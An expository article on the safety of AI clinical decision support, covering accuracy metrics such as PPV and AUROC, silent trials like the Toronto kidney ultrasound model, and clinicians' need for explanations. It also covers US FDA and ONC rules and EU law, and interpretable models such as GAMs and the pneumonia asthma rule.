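# The safety of AI clinical decision support: explanations, patient privacy, and the gap between test accuracy and clinical use

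## What is AI clinical decision support, and how can it harm a patient?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information, predictions or recommendations to help with a decision about a particular patient's care. *Clinical Decision Support*, an introductory page from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, lists reminders, chart summaries, documentation templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for one condition) alongside help with diagnosis. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first computerized CDS to the 1970s, when the systems connected poorly to other hospital systems, took a long time to use and were rarely used outside universities. Today CDS often runs inside the electronic health record, the database that holds a patient's diagnoses, test results,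 prescriptions and notes, so advice can appear while the clinician is writing an order.

"AI" in this context usually means a system that learned its behaviour from data. Many systems in daily use instead follow rules written by people. These older, rule-based systems are also relevant here because both types can harm patients in much the same ways, and hospitals have had longer to observe the rule-based ones.

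### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of clinical decision support applies fixed rules written by experts, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, show a warning". The software checks every order against these rules. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that screens prescriptions this way. The software shows a line of warning text before the physician confirms the order, using a commercial database that covers doses, allergies, pregnancy, drug interactions and other risks. The hospital later switched to a cheaper database, which covered fewer drugs and had no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or about drugs unsuited to a patient's disease. The software gives no warning when a rule is missing, but such gaps are easy to look up.

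Risk scores replace the written rule with a formula that a computer fits to past health records. Developers take the records of thousands of earlier patients, mark which patients later had the event in question, and let an algorithm find the combination of age, blood pressure, laboratory results and other data that best separates the two groups. The formula then gives each new patient a score. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard case of a model that failed outside its developer's own tests.

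Image and signal readers analyse scans, photographs or continuous traces such as electrocardiograms. LumineticsCore, sold in Europe as IDx-DR, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found evidence from a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, but only from tests on stored images for several other eye-image products.

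Language models, the newest kind, produce text. A clinician can type a question and get an answer, or the model can comment on a note as the clinician writes it, as in a tool that researchers have tested in Kenyan clinics. Unlike a risk score, which answers one question with one number, a language model will respond to almost any question, and its mistakes are written in fluent sentences. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that such text can omit a critical alternative diagnosis, build on a false premise in the question, or express unjustified certainty.

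### From the patient's data to the treatment

An ultrasound model from Toronto is a convenient example because its developers published what happened at nearly every step. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. The swelling goes away by itself in some infants, but others need an operation. To find out which infants need one, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and sometimes add tests that involve radioactive tracers, needles and urinary catheters. The team hoped that a model could use early ultrasound images to tell the two groups apart and spare some infants those tests.

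The software receives two images of each kidney and can use only the data it is given. Gaps in the data tend to cause missed cases. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule-based system that reminded clinicians to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed, because these patients are prone to dangerous infections. The reminder fired only if the operation appeared on the patient's problem list, a structured summary of diagnoses. Of the patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy, 71% had no such entry, so the reminder, though medically sound, did not fire for most of the people who needed it.

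A model's inputs can also come too late. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that some models depend on the results of tests that a doctor orders only after suspecting the disease. Those results do not exist before anyone suspects it, when a warning would help most.

AI clinical decision support can also leak patient data. Records have to reach the computer that runs the model, and every copy can be stolen or lost. Kwong and colleagues ran their model on a local machine and sent nothing over the internet, which removes one route for a leak. But a trained model can still reveal information about the patients whose records were used to train it.

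The model uses the images to calculate a probability that the kidney is obstructed. To turn that probability into advice, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the software flags the patient. In Toronto, the clinicians agreed to aim for a threshold that would catch 90% of the obstructed kidneys, because they judged a miss to be especially harmful. But a lower threshold also flags more infants who do not need surgery, and a false alarm could mean a catheter and a dose of radiation for a baby who would have recovered anyway.

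The clinician then has to notice the result. The Toronto interface displayed the probability beside the images. Designers of drug warnings face a harder choice, because their warnings appear all day. A warning can interrupt the physician and require a click, or it can appear as a passive line of text, as in the emergency department above. Passive text may tire physicians less, but it may also have less effect on what they do. In alert fatigue, clinicians worn down by too many unimportant alerts begin to dismiss alerts regardless of their importance. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* explicitly includes the dismissal of relevant alerts in its definition. If a clinician ignores correct advice that was displayed on time, the patient is no better off than if the system had missed the case.

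Clinicians can also follow wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, divides the resulting errors into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came). It adds that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider anything else. An error of omission can happen when a nurse who has come to rely on a sepsis alarm takes the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

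Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the experimenters made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI product was not real, and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these percentages should not be taken as estimates for a working clinic.

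Most of these errors physically affect the patient at the treatment step, when the infant has an operation, a catheter, or neither. A leak of patient data is the exception, since it can hurt the patient whatever the doctor decides. Even an accurate prediction doesn't help the patient if the clinician would have done the same thing without the software, or if no treatment works.

### What the accuracy figures mean

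Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the condition it is meant to detect.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 24 of the 30 and misses 6. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag. At a specificity of 90%, it does not flag 873 of the other 970 but flags the remaining 97.

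| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition. Here it is 24 out of 121, or about 20%, so four in five alarms are false. This happens even though the system correctly leaves 90% of the patients without the condition unflagged, because there are 970 of them. The 10% it wrongly flags come to 97 patients, while the 80% it catches of the 30 patients with the condition come to only 24. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 240 correct flags and 70 false ones, and the PPV would be 77%.

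Developers often report a different figure first, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented hospital, pairing each of the 30 patients who have the condition with each of the 970 who don't gives 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, a model with the sensitivity and specificity above has an AUROC of about 0.93, so the patient with the condition has the higher score in roughly 27,000 pairs.

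That figure sounds excellent, but it would be the same with 300 sick patients as with 30. Every pair contains one patient with the condition and one without, however rare the condition is on the ward, so the figure doesn't reflect the rarity that produced the 97 false alarms.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the hospital could lower the threshold until sensitivity reached 90%, and specificity would fall to 80%. The system would now find 27 of the 30 patients, three more than before, and raise 194 false alarms, 97 more than before. PPV would fall to 12%, but the AUROC would still be 0.93. Whether finding three more patients justifies 97 more false alarms depends on the disease and on what the staff do with a flag.

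This happens with real early warning scores, which predict when a hospital patient is about to deteriorate. Deterioration is rare, at about 0.02 per patient-day, and *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the AUROC, also called the C-statistic, is no use for deciding whether to introduce such a score. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* reports the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity for the widely used National Early Warning Score. Sensitivity was 71.9% with the threshold at a PPV of 5%, and fell to 41.5% at a PPV of 10%, where nine in ten alarms are still false.

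The final version of the Toronto kidney model had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54% on 711 kidney observations, 75 of them obstructed. Those figures imply about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, so the PPV is again about 20%. The model also left about 340 unobstructed kidneys unflagged, which could be a benefit if the alternative is to send all those infants for further tests. Neither the PPV nor these counts can be calculated from the AUROC alone.

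Moving the threshold also changes which patients get attention. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this on several patient datasets. In one, with 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, the decision flipped for as many as 49.1% of patients across the thresholds they tried.

The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 15% risk of dying within 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients with that prediction should die. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But a clinician who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would then leave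 untreated all the patients whose true risk lies between 10% and 20%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns of this kind of systematic under- or overtreatment, and notes that studies report calibration less often than discrimination, the ranking ability that the AUROC measures. To check calibration properly, Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. In the invented hospital, where 3% have the condition, that would take nearly 6,700 people.

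### The order of testing

No single study can detect all of these problems, so the usual advice is to test in stages. Each stage can show something that the previous one cannot.

1. Retrospective validation tests the model on records of care already given, and shows whether the pattern it learned holds for patients outside the training data.
2. External validation tests it on patients from hospitals other than those whose data trained it, and shows whether the pattern survives a change of place, equipment and population.
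3. A silent trial runs the model on live data without showing its output to clinicians, and shows whether the hospital's own data feed delivers what the model needs, in time and in the right form.
4. Prospective evaluation tests the model on new patients as their care happens; at this point clinicians see the output, and the study shows what they do with it.
5. A randomised trial assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the system, and shows whether the system changed what happened to the patients.
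6. Monitoring follows the system through routine use, and shows whether its performance lasts as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

Two published models show why the second stage is needed. Alkan and colleagues describe a tool that predicts which patients will not recover from a first episode of psychosis. Its AUROC was 0.74 in internal tests and 0.73 at other sites. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it to the local data raised the AUROC to 0.75. Both models had performed well on their developers' own records, so those results did not indicate which one would do worse elsewhere.

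The kidney model failed in its silent trial. Its AUROC had been 0.90 on held-out images from the original data. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it on new patients without showing the output to the clinicians treating them, and the AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%. The team first suspected that it failed because the new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

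Most of the problem came from the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 on a further group of patients. Nobody had guessed this from the stored data. No clinician had seen the predictions, so no infant had an operation because of them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the developers of a chest X-ray system for Britain's National Health Service took the same precaution and used the results to choose the system's settings.

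A successful silent trial cannot show whether a system benefits patients, because nobody acts on its output. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends using the silent trial to check for delay, missing data and coverage, and a separate comparative study to test whether acting on the flags helps patients or just creates unnecessary reviews. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also says that passing a silent trial does not by itself justify putting a system into clinical use.

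Few products are tested in trials that measure patient outcomes. Randomised trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* acknowledges. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and they found only three that had been tested for their effect on patients. The search would miss trials that were neither registered nor published, and not every device on the FDA's list is decision support. Even so, outcome trials would still be rare unless the search missed a great many.

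Monitoring needs to continue for as long as a system is in use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* proposes that hospitals track changes in the data, performance in patient subgroups, safety events, new software versions, new treatment guidelines and repeated overrides by clinicians. Hospitals would also decide beforehand which findings will lead them to recalibrate, suspend or retire the system. A rise in overrides could mean that the advice has got worse or that staff have stopped reading it.

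## Why do clinicians and regulators want to see the reasons behind the advice?

A clinician who sees "risk: 80%" on a screen can accept the figure, reject it or look into it, but the number alone gives little help in choosing. In interviews and surveys, clinicians usually ask for more than the number. They have several reasons for asking, and an explanation that satisfies one may be useless for another. In the United States, whether software shows the basis of its advice also helps determine whether it needs regulatory review.

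### What clinicians want the reasons for

Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a systematic review, searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and included 22 studies, 17 of them purely qualitative and 18 from high-income countries. Such studies record what clinicians say they want but can't show whether providing it would improve patient care.

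The most obvious reason is to catch mistakes. In a Greek survey that the review summarises, Panagoulias and colleagues found that medical staff and students rated a system's reasoning and certainty as very important, particularly when the system contradicted their own diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees with the software has to work out which of them is wrong, whereas an explanation probably won't change what a doctor does if they already agree. Brazilian oncologists interviewed by Morais and colleagues liked charts of the factors that most influenced a prediction, but they also wanted to trace how the system reached its result.

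Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a model on invented patient records. The model uses patients' questionnaires to estimate whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia fits best. Its screen showed which answers counted for and against the prediction, along with a plot of the model's uncertainty. The psychologists valued both features, and the list of points for and against resembled their own reasoning. That resemblance is also a risk, because people easily trust reasoning that looks like their own, even when it is wrong.

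Clinicians also have to answer for what they do. A surgeon who operates on a child because of a high score may have to defend the operation to colleagues, to the hospital and possibly in court, and citing the computer's recommendation is a poor defence. The evidence on this point is thinner. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed intensive-care and emergency clinicians, who saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The 2025 review lists unclear responsibility among the policy problems that hold back doctors' use of AI. The Danish psychologists were willing to rely on the model only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, and only if the system flagged any risk of suicide. A clinician interviews every patient after that screening, so no decision would rest on the model alone.

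Patients and their families will also ask for reasons. A mother in Toronto who learns that her baby needs a catheter and a radioactive tracer will learn little from being told that a model estimated the probability of obstruction at 0.7. When Helman and colleagues asked American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about AI tools, their concerns included where the display would sit and how patients and families would see it. Families may need a different explanation from the one that helps the doctor. Wolf and Ringland found that non-expert users preferred plain language, pictures and everyday examples, whereas the Brazilian oncologists had asked for more detail.

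The last reason is that the model may lack relevant facts. Wang and colleagues interviewed doctors in rural Chinese clinics, where the decision support recommended tests and medicines that the clinics did not have. In a study by Liaw and colleagues, clinicians who manage diabetes said a prediction tool adds little for a doctor who already knows the patient well. The Danish psychologists wanted the model to take in free text as well as questionnaires before they would trust it with more complicated cases. A doctor who can see which facts went into the advice can tell which were left out and adjust for them. A list of the inputs may be enough for this, since the doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation.

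### The American test for exempt software

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before anyone can sell them. In the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, Congress took some decision support out of this system. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
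2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

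The first criterion rules out much medical AI. The Toronto kidney model reads ultrasound images, so American law would treat it as a device however well it explained itself. The FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements, so a single blood glucose result can pass as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor cannot. The second criterion covers medical information of the kind that clinicians could discuss among themselves and whose relevance rests on well-accepted sources. The third excludes software for patients and software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment.

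For the fourth criterion, which concerns the reasons behind the advice, FDA guidance recommends that developers state what the product is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the inputs, explain how to obtain them and specify the data quality required. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients resemble the people in the data. The output for each patient should point out relevant unknowns, such as a missing or corrupted laboratory value. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not its workings are a trade secret.

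Most of that information describes the product as a whole, and a developer could print it once in a manual. But one of the FDA's examples of failure involves more than that. The tool reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has plenty of time to think. It still fails because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it uses or whether the validation data were independent of the training data, and is not told "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A model that combines hundreds of inputs does not automatically provide a short list of key variables, so its developer needs either a simpler model or a separate method that produces such a list afterwards.

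Under the exemption, software that lets clinicians check its advice can be sold without the FDA checking whether the advice is any good. Congress in effect made the clinician the safeguard, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well clinicians check the advice. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, which is a reason to doubt that clinicians will reliably catch bad advice.

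### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion strictly. Software was a device if it gave one answer where it could have given a list of options, or if it gave a patient's risk score for a specific disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares that text with the revision of 6 January 2026 and finds that the FDA deleted both statements.

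The agency replaced them with enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules even though they still apply. The new policy covers software that makes a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails the third criterion, and the FDA could change its policy. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, blurs this distinction by describing single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device".

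Developers may find it hard to know when the policy applies. Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA has not defined how to decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. Specialists often disagree on such questions.

The FDA's position on risk scores is also unclear. The agency will not oversee a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It will oversee the same score if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it adds genetic data with no established relevance. Another example of a score it will not oversee estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell from the guidance at what point between one day and 90 days a prediction stops being urgent. They also worry that risk scores may harm patients if nobody has validated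 them properly, and ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of safety.

The FDA also slightly relaxed its advice on the fourth criterion. Developers can now summarise the method at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading them. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome this. Busy clinicians may welcome it too, although a shorter summary gives them less of the reasoning to check.

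The agency still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but it has changed its legal reasoning. In 2022 it discussed time pressure and automation bias under the third criterion. It now discusses them under the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In a corrected version of the guidance dated 29 January 2026, the agency removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion, although many of the examples at the end still cite both criteria.

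Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper to support its concern about automation bias. That citation is thin support, though the bias is better documented than one would guess from it. But the FDA's policy depends on the claim that urgency makes the bias worse, which the mammogram experiment did not test.

The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. Covington, and Gonzalez and Newberger, remark that the guidance does not discuss AI, which is nearly right, since "AI/ML techniques" appears only once, in a list of methods that a developer might summarise. So a learned model can pass the test in principle. Covington adds that the FDA has left open how it will treat chatbots for clinicians, and a language model that answers almost any question is hard to fit into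 a test that starts from a stated purpose and list of inputs.

### A sepsis alert and a drug suggestion

Two simple products show how the test works. One reads laboratory results and vital signs from the health record and sounds an alert when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. The other reads a patient's cholesterol results, age and sex, and lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs from a treatment guideline.

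| Criterion | Sepsis alert | List of cholesterol drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes with occasional measurements, fails with hourly or continuous ones | Passes |
| 2. Works on medical information | Passes on the same condition | Passes |
| 3. Recommends without directing | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and an alarm | Passes, because it offers options |
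| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Passes if the clinician can see the guideline and how the patient matches it |
| Result | Device | Exempt |

The FDA lists a sepsis alert among its examples of devices. Its enforcement discretion policy does not cover the alert, because software must still meet the fourth criterion to qualify. The alert fails that criterion because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for it. A fuller explanation of the calculation would not help, because it would take longer to read.

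The drug tool is exempt, but small changes can alter that. Suppose it recommends only one antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In 2022, giving only one option would have made it a device. Now the FDA does not intend to regulate it if no other choice is clinically appropriate. If the tool also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will oversee it.

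The fourth criterion is harder to meet when software draws on a database instead of a guideline. The FDA gives the example of a tool that ranks depression treatments by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. The tool fails the criterion because the clinician cannot obtain the full study reports and the tool does not identify the studies that most closely matched the patient. A doctor can look up a published guideline and see whether the software applied it correctly, but to check a ranking drawn from data, the doctor depends on the developer to supply the evidence behind it.

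### The European route

European law has no equivalent of the fourth criterion, so a product gains no exemption by showing its reasons. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. For these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the evidence on safety and performance. The cholesterol list, which is exempt in the United States, would probably need a certificate in Europe.

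The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds other duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most decision support that learned from data. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a simple version of the cholesterol list could be a medical device without being an AI system.

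Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not plainly require an explanation of every prediction.

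Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias. The FDA's thinking is similar, but in the United States a clinician's ability to review the advice can take a product out of regulation, whereas in Europe it is a regulatory requirement.

Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the systems listed in the Act's third annex, and being a medical device does not put a product on that list. The list includes emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient whose doctor followed an ordinary diagnostic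 model would have to seek an explanation by other means, such as data protection law.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but the EU's amendment of the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that these requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices and that device law should cover the matter instead. Under that proposal, the two articles might never apply to clinical decision support in their present form.

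### The label that ONC is removing

The United States had a second route to disclosure, through health record software. ONC certifies these systems, and hospitals use certified ones to take part in some Medicare programmes. In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

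The rule took effect for predictive tools in January 2025. Any certified system that offers such a tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, has to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also have to apply risk management to the tools. The California Attorney General (2026) likened the attributes to a nutrition label, which is a fair comparison because they describe the product but do not explain its advice about a particular patient.

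ONC has now decided to withdraw the requirement. In a proposed rule called HTI-5, it planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, revise seven others and, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, "fully remove" the "model card" requirements, its name for the attributes. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model card requirements. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so model cards remain compulsory only until then.

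Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

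A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and supervise software, rather than doctors at the bedside. This is a fair point, because a committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert needs to know where the developer tested it and to have a record of the vendor's promises to compare with later results. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the purchase contract, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital.

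Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the discrimination rule now sets the only federal minimum requirements for decision support outside the FDA's device review. A vendor that claims the Cures Act exemption still has to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and the FDA's guidance on how to do so overlaps with the HTI-1 list. But the vendor judges for itself whether it has met that requirement, and the guidance is not binding.

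### Would proof of effect be better?

If clinicians seldom open the label, explanations may matter less than clinicians say. The philosopher Alex John London made a broader version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that doctors have never had to know why a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without agreement on how it stabilizes mood. These drugs are justified by evidence that they help, and London wanted the same standard for AI. He argued that developers should demonstrate that a model is accurate and reliable for a defined use, and that hospitals should not choose a less accurate model just because they can follow its reasoning.

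A convincing mechanism can also lead doctors to use harmful drugs, which further supports his argument. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on two of them than on the placebo.

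The usual reply is that a drug is more stable than a model. Every tablet sold after a drug trial contains the same compound that was tested, and the label states which patients the evidence covers. A model receives new data in every hospital, and the data keep changing after it is installed. The kidney model failed its silent trial largely because a file format had changed.

Changing data are a good reason not to treat one trial as final, but a weaker reason to want explanations. A test on new patients exposed the kidney model's failure. An explanation might have drawn attention to the problem sooner if it had shown the model responding to something other than the kidney, but the direct remedy for changing data is to keep testing.

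London's argument also answers some of the clinicians' reasons better than others. If a good trial has shown that patients do better with a system, a doctor has less need to check each piece of advice and can cite the trial to colleagues and patients, just as for aspirin. But a doctor in a rural clinic cannot learn from a trial that the software has no data on which medicines the clinic has run out of. Doctors know when to withhold aspirin because its label warns about stomach ulcers and bleeding. A similar label for software would list its inputs, its known risks and the patients on whom the developer tested it. The HTI-1 label included much of this information, which a developer can supply even for a completely opaque model.

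London's standard would let a hospital accept proof of a product's effect on patients in place of an explanation. The main practical difficulty is that few products have such proof. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three FDA-authorised AI devices that had been tested for their effect on patients, and exempt decision support does not go through the FDA at all.

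## How can a prediction be explained?

A developer can make a prediction explainable in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The other is to build an opaque model and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation after the prediction is made. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong, so it matters how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output.

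### Models that a person can read

The simplest interpretable model is a point score. The National Early Warning Score, for example, gives a patient points for abnormal breathing, pulse, temperature and other signs, and a nurse can add them up on paper. Doctors devised many such scores by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the items and points from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an example from criminal justice, in which an algorithm picked five yes-or-no items about a prisoner's age and past arrests. Each item is worth one point or minus one, and the risk of rearrest ranges from 12% to 95% depending on the total.

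A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above one level and then whether blood pressure is below another, and each path ends in a prediction. Trees are readable only while they are small. Algorithms that add one question at a time may use 200 conditions where five would have predicted just as well. Rudin prefers to search for the model that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

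If λ is 0.01, the tree gains a condition only when that condition cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, so an interpretable model can take more work to build than an opaque one.

Logistic regression multiplies each of the patient's measurements by a fixed weight and adds the results to a baseline. The total is the log odds of the event, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns it into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, but a single weight can only make the risk rise or fall steadily as the measurement increases. It can't represent the risk from body temperature, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

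A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used GAMs to predict death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. A baseline of −2.2, in log-odds, corresponds to a risk of 10%. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, and the temperature curve adds 1 or more for a fever above 41.5°C. If nothing else changes the risk, a patient with both has a total of at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of at least 30%. The model can also include the joint effects of a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a doctor can read from a colour chart.

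### The asthma rule

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project that aimed to tell which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

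The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Since the records reflected all that care, no model could learn from them how asthmatic patients would fare without it. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

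The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma field, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what other patterns like this the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

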